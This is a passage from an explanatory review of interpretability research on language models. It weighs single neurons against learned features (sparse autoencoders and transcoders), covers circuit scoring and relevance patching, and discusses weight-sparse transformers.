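A stronger editing method, ROME, changes an MLP layer's weights instead of a few neurons. It almost always produced the intended answer, but Niu and colleagues found that the change didn't extend to closely related statements. After they edited GPT-2 XL to say that Canada's capital was Rome, the model still continued "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for "tooth pain".

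These failures are good evidence against the idea that the edits changed one record that the model uses whenever a fact comes up. But the MLPs could still contain factual information. The model might store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" separately from "Ottawa is the capital of Canada", so that changing one leaves the other intact. Part of the disagreement is about what should count as knowledge. Dai and colleagues tested whether neurons affect an answer, while Niu and colleagues also expect knowledge to hold when a fact is reworded or reversed.

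Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested whether rewording a question changes which neurons are found for a fact, by running a separate search for each wording. They measured consistency as the number of neurons found for at least two wordings, divided by the number found for at least one. In Llama 3 8B, 77% of facts counted as inconsistent under all three search methods. Even the remaining facts had average consistency scores below 0.2.

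For inconsistent facts, erasing the neurons found for one wording hardly affected the others (0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for consistent facts). Erasing the neurons found for all the wordings had a much larger effect (0.40), but it also more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Chen and colleagues conclude that these neurons belong to a particular query more than to a fact.

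### New evidence from 2025 and 2026

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons associated with a type of fact rather than a single fact. Switching off more of these neurons made the model get more facts wrong, but many were involved in several types of fact, and switching some off improved the model's answers about other types. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) similarly argues that knowledge neurons have limited effects and mix unrelated facts.

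*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied Dai and colleagues' neuron scores to the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the top neurons should have differed between prompts if they stored individual facts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh argues that these neurons push the model towards common words like "the", and that removing them lets through an answer that attention has already supplied.

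The recurrence is strong evidence that those neurons don't store facts, but it doesn't settle the question for BERT, as Balogh acknowledges. Balogh also took the top 20 neurons for each prompt, whereas Dai and colleagues kept only neurons that recurred across wordings of a fact. The rise in probability is puzzling too, because zeroing a neuron with a positive score should lower the right answer's probability. Interactions between the 20 neurons could cause the rise, or a ranking that ignores the sign of the scores.

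A change in the model's confidence could also explain the result. Balogh describes a group of 20 neurons in this layer partly by the words they promote and suppress, but four of them (584, 2123, 2378 and 2910) are among Stolfo and colleagues' six entropy neurons. Neuron 2910 is also one of the eight that kept recurring. If some of the neurons Balogh removed normally make the model less confident, removing them could raise the probability of a right answer that the model already favoured, whatever words they promote. Repeating the test with the normalisation's divisor held constant would show how much of the rise comes from this change in confidence.

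The best recent evidence that single neurons matter for facts comes from neurons that respond to particular people and places, rather than to individual facts. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that respond strongly and consistently to one name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump". They chose one MLP neuron for each of 200 well-known names. Almost all of these neurons were in the first six layers, whereas Dai and colleagues had found most of their neurons near the top of BERT.

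Multiplying the neuron for Barack Obama by −3 reduced a score for recalling facts about Obama from 1 to 0.123, while the score for Trump stayed at 0.996. Across all 200 names, 131 neurons passed this kind of test. But multiplying by −3 reverses and amplifies the neuron's signal, so the result doesn't show how much the model would lose if the neuron were removed.

Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating one neuron could make the model recall facts about a name that wasn't in the question. They replaced the name with "X", gave X the average internal state for a name, and activated the neuron. The right answer began with one of the model's top five predictions for 63.3% of questions, compared with 1.8% when they activated another name's neuron. These figures cover only neurons that had passed the suppression test and questions the model could already answer. The researchers also chose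 the best activation strength for each name, moving the neuron up to 200 times its usual distance from the average. Results in other model families were weaker and less consistent.

The researchers interpret the neurons as access points to facts stored elsewhere. The search usually found the same neuron when a name was misspelled, abbreviated or written in another language, which suggests that these neurons respond to more than a particular string of letters. But the neurons don't always distinguish between things with similar names. The search chose one neuron for both Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another for both Japan and the Empire of Japan. All four entities passed the suppression test, so these two neurons seem to give the model access to facts about anything with "Madrid" or "Japan" in its name.

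## Whether single neurons are the right unit of explanation

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer represents more features (properties of the input) than it has neurons by giving the features overlapping directions. If superposition is common, the network's natural units are directions that each involve several neurons, and a description of one neuron will often be incomplete.

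### Three features in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons and must represent three features: French text, computer code and recipes. It can give them directions 120 degrees apart:

French = (1, 0)

code = (−0.5, 0.87)

recipes = (−0.5, −0.87)

The neurons' activations are the sum of the directions of the features present. A later layer reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and setting negative results to zero.

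| Features present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | French reading | Code reading | Recipe reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Code | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Recipes | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| French and recipes | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The readings are exact when only one feature is present, but for a French recipe, the reading for each of its features is half the correct value. This error matters less when features are rare. If each feature independently occurs in 1% of texts, only about 1% of the texts with at least one feature have more than one, compared with 57% if each feature occurs in half of all texts.

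Neuron 1 is polysemantic. Its highest activations are all on French, but its lowest are on a mixture of code and recipes. Setting it to zero removes French completely and lowers the readings for code and recipes from 1 to 0.75. A probe on neuron 1 alone can't tell code from recipes, but a probe on both neurons can.

Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in small networks trained to compress a list of features and recover it. One network had two dimensions for five features. When the features were always present, it stored only the two most important. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged in a pentagon. Similar networks without a nonlinearity never stored more features than they had dimensions, because interference would have added more error than storing the extra features removed.

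Large layers have far more room for this. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Still, Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of what they found applies to real networks. Their working definition of a feature is a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, which they acknowledge is slightly circular.

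### Sparse autoencoders and their problems

If features are directions, researchers need a way to find them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) takes a vector of activations x and computes

f = g(W_enc (x − b_pre) + b_enc)

where g is a nonlinearity such as ReLU and the list f is longer than x. A second matrix then reconstructs x from f. Training makes the reconstruction as accurate as possible while keeping most entries of f at zero. In the example above, an SAE could learn the three directions and produce the three readings, each specific to one feature. A closely related network, the transcoder, predicts an MLP's output from its input, so it can stand in for the whole layer.

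*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) attributes the move away from neurons largely to automated tests that rate learned features as easier to interpret. But the examples that most strongly activated random directions in BERT were also coherent, so being easy to interpret isn't enough to show that a model uses a feature.

SAEs also lose information. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one point in the network with the reconstruction from an SAE with 16 million features. GPT-4's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of its compute. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits what the SAE fails to reconstruct into a linear and a nonlinear component, and finds that both contribute to the worse predictions. An explanation that uses only the learned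 features therefore leaves out information that affects the model's predictions.

The features an SAE finds also depend on how researchers train it. In feature splitting, a larger SAE replaces one broad feature with several narrower ones. In absorption, a specific feature activates in place of a general one in some cases where both apply. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and texts about dogs contain both. If the SAE activates a separate feature for each, the activations add up to 2. It can instead use one "dog" feature that points halfway between the two directions, with an activation of √2 (about 1.41). The reconstruction is equally good and the penalty on activations is lower, so training favours this solution. The "animal" feature then stays off for dogs, but its top examples would not reveal this. *A is for Absorption* (2024) proves that the penalty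 favours absorption whenever one feature is a special case of another.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations perfectly without learning the right features. Suppose a layer's activations always lie along one direction, v. An SAE could learn v itself, or it could learn two directions tilted 60 degrees to either side, which add up to v. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that infinitely many SAEs can reconstruct such a signal perfectly, provided they can activate at least two features at once. Ablation is also misleading here. Removing one of the two tilted features causes as much error as removing both, and more if the tilt is steeper.

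*Sparse Transformer* (2026) tests transcoders and SAEs on a model whose MLP output is, by design, the sum of a few known neuron vectors. The transcoder's vectors had a 52.6% higher average cosine similarity to the true ones than the SAE's did. This is a reason to prefer transcoders, but the test uses the neurons' own vectors as the correct answer, so it can't show whether neurons are the right units in an ordinary model.

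### Scoring a circuit

Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too early. They compared neurons with SAE features as building blocks for circuits, which are small parts of a network that account for a particular behaviour. They used two scores:

faithfulness = [m(circuit only) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(all but the circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

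Here m is the average difference between the logits of the right and wrong answers. "Circuit only" means that every unit outside the circuit stays at its average value, and "nothing" means that all units do. A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness. For example, if m is 5 for the full model, 1 for nothing, 4.8 for circuit only and 1.2 for all but the circuit, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.05.

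The completeness score can reveal redundancy. In a network that outputs min(1, a + b), with ablated neurons set to zero, a circuit containing only a has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But its completeness score is 1, the worst result, because the full network can still produce the output from b when a is ablated.

Earlier comparisons treated the coordinates of the MLP's output as neurons, probably because many SAEs reconstruct this vector. Arora and colleagues instead used MLP neurons, which have a privileged basis, and found circuits about 100 times smaller. The earlier baseline had therefore made neurons look much worse than they were.

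### How RelP assigns credit

SAE circuits were still somewhat smaller than neuron circuits at this point. Attribution was done with integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path between two sets of activations and needed ten backward passes through the model. Arora and colleagues switched to relevance patching, which needs only one. They developed it at the same time as *RelP* (2025) and also call it RelP.

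RelP scores a neuron as attribution patching does, by multiplying the difference in its activation between two prompts by a gradient, but it modifies the gradient by treating each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant. For example, Swish(z) equals z × σ(z), where σ(z) is between 0 and 1. At z = −1.28, Swish reaches its minimum of about −0.28, so its gradient is zero. An ordinary gradient therefore gives z a score of zero, even though changing z to 0 would change the output from −0.28 to 0. RelP fixes σ(z) at its current value of 0.22 and gives z a score of −1.28 × 0.22, or −0.28, which is the actual difference in output.

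Gated neurons need one more correction because they multiply two inputs. If the inputs are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but multiplying each input by its gradient gives each a score of 6, for a total of 12. RelP halves these scores so that they add up to 6.

RelP also holds the attention weights and the normalisation's divisor constant, so it does not count a neuron's effect on either. It therefore misses how entropy neurons work, which is by changing the divisor. These simplifications affect only the choice of neurons, because the tests of faithfulness and completeness run on the original model.

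*RelP* compares attribution scores with the effects of replacing activations in eight models. RelP was more accurate than ordinary gradient attribution, particularly for the residual stream and MLP outputs. The advantage is less clear for circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, where RelP and a simpler gradient method both had an average error of 0.08 on the MIB benchmark.

### About 200 neurons for verb agreement

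The main test used subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. For example, "The secretaries near the cars" should continue with "have" rather than "has". Arora and colleagues chose the circuits using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four templates and evaluated them on 40 other pairs.

With RelP, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching circuits of SAE features. The same neuron at two token positions counts as two units, but the total is still a tiny fraction of the model's MLP neurons. Circuits of neurons were also much smaller than circuits of MLP outputs in two Gemma 2 models, and in tests where the attribution method was given only one sentence from each pair.

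Many of the neurons had recognisable roles. At the subject and the preposition after it, the circuit mostly contained middle-layer neurons for the noun's grammatical number. Just before the verb, it contained late-layer neurons for the verb's grammatical number. One neuron activated on plural nouns in several languages. Llama's circuit is small relative to the model, but it is far more spread out than that of the LSTM Lakretz and colleagues studied, which relied heavily on two units for long-distance agreement.

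### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Arora and colleagues also traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct answers "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The answer requires two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues had used transcoder features to study the same question in a Claude model and found evidence for both steps.

The researchers used RelP to find 257 neurons in Llama that each contributed at least 0.5% of the total logit for the model's top five predictions. From these, they picked 23 with particularly meaningful automatic descriptions and sorted them into six groups matching those in the Claude study: "capital" (six neurons), "state" (six), "Dallas" (two), "Texas" (two), "say a capital" (four) and "say Austin" (three).

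To test a group, they multiplied its activations by a number between −4 and 4. Every group except "state" could change the model's top answer, and the changes fitted the labels. When they suppressed the "Texas" neurons, for example, the model still named a state capital, but of a different state.

Another test multiplied the activation of one "say a capital" neuron by values from 0 to 2 on 50 similar questions. In most cases, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". This supports the idea that the model works out the state before the capital. It is weaker evidence that this neuron alone does the second step, since most questions about Dallas make "Texas" a likely answer anyway.

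Three of the neurons are not specific to the words in their labels. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. One "say Austin" neuron is described in terms of words ending in "un". These neurons may still work together to identify Dallas or produce "Austin".

### What the neuron circuits leave out

The agreement sentences follow fixed templates, and the questions about capitals all have the same form. This uniformity makes circuits easier to find and compare, but a circuit that handles one template may be only part of what the model uses to process agreement or geography in ordinary text.

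Choosing 23 of the 257 neurons by hand also makes the Dallas circuit look simpler than it is. The near-perfect agreement scores don't apply to these 23 neurons, and the researchers chose the multiplier separately for each group. Scaling similarly sized groups of the other 234 neurons would show how much the readable ones differ from the rest.

Arora and colleagues also excluded 12 neurons that appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many token positions, because they seemed to carry no information about the task. Excluding them is reasonable when explaining what is special about a task, but a complete explanation of how the model produces the answer would have to include them. In the same model, Ji and colleagues found that removing 90 units active on every kind of prompt destroyed all the abilities they tested.

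Small circuits can still be too large to understand. A circuit needed about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons for agreement to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%. Arora and colleagues say that even the neurons in a reasonably comprehensive circuit are too many for a person to interpret easily.

*ADAG* tries to automate this work. For each neuron, it measures how much every earlier token contributed to the activation and how much the neuron contributed to each likely next token. It then groups neurons that are similar in both respects and writes a description of each group. The whole context matters because, beyond the first three layers, the eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation less and less well.

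On the questions about capitals, descriptions written by a language model predicted the groups' inputs about as well as human ones did (average correlations of 0.774 and 0.779, respectively) and predicted the groups' effects on the output better (0.812 and 0.648). However, the groups were not well separated. *ADAG* scored 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64, on a scale where 0 means overlapping groups and 1 means well-separated ones.

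### The case for learned features

The best argument for learned features is that they can isolate concepts that have no dedicated neuron in the model. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with MLP neurons. They treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features and kept only the strongest few dozen in each layer.

In a test on 1,500 two-word phrases, the best neuron for each phrase scored an average AUROC of 0.988 at detecting it. But the passage that activated that neuron most almost never contained the phrase at the point of activation. For the best transcoder feature, the top passage did contain it there for 75.6% of phrases. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same problem with neurons that seemed to detect "social security".

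Similarly, when Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons activated in one layer, rather than a dedicated "red" neuron. The transcoder combined two to four neurons into features specific to red. Learned features should help in this way if concepts are in superposition.

Transcoder features were also clearly easier to interpret than neurons when the test sampled the whole range of activations. When it used only the highest activations, the two did about equally well.

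The same study found strong evidence for neurons as the unit of explanation. Many transcoder features were near copies of single neurons, with closely matching input and output directions. In the later layers of many transcoders, these copies accounted for more than half of all feature activations. In one case study, removing the contributions of features that copied 28 arithmetic neurons reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

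The other features were less stable across pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only about 22,000 of them had a close match in the other transcoder, and about half of those were copies of neurons. The copies also accounted for almost all the similarity in how the transcoder and the original MLP respond to small changes in their input.

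Neurons also preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders when used to replace the MLP, although this required training a linear correction to the neurons' combined output. Transcoders reconstructed the layer's output more accurately, but some of that extra accuracy seems to make no difference to the predictions.

A feature that doesn't reappear after retraining could still describe something real, since several sets of features may fit the same activations. Retraining a transcoder doesn't change the language model's neurons, but few of them have close matches in a retrained language model. Shabalin and Piotrowski are uncertain whether the model itself represents features like "red" or the two-word phrases.

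The results favour neurons mainly in later layers, where copies of neurons are common. In early layers, copies are much rarer and transcoders may have an advantage. The main comparison also covers only dense models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, which has many more neurons and uses only some of them for each token, the best neuron passed the check for 20.1% of phrases.

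### Training models with fewer connections

Another option is to train a model whose neurons are easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, which made the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

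On 20 simple coding tasks, the circuits in these models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. One circuit, which determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark, has only 12 units and nine connections. One of its neurons activates on either kind of opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark, then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

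The researchers also used a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. The model tracked how deeply lists were nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole context. The researchers reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average, and the model did fail to close long nested lists correctly. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

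*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the work from neurons to single weights. It reports that people can individually interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models, unlike the weights in ordinary models.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, and some of their neurons are still polysemantic, especially in circuits for harder tasks. Gao and colleagues therefore also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing ordinary model. They trained the sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply that change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. They call these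 results preliminary, and both models had only four layers.
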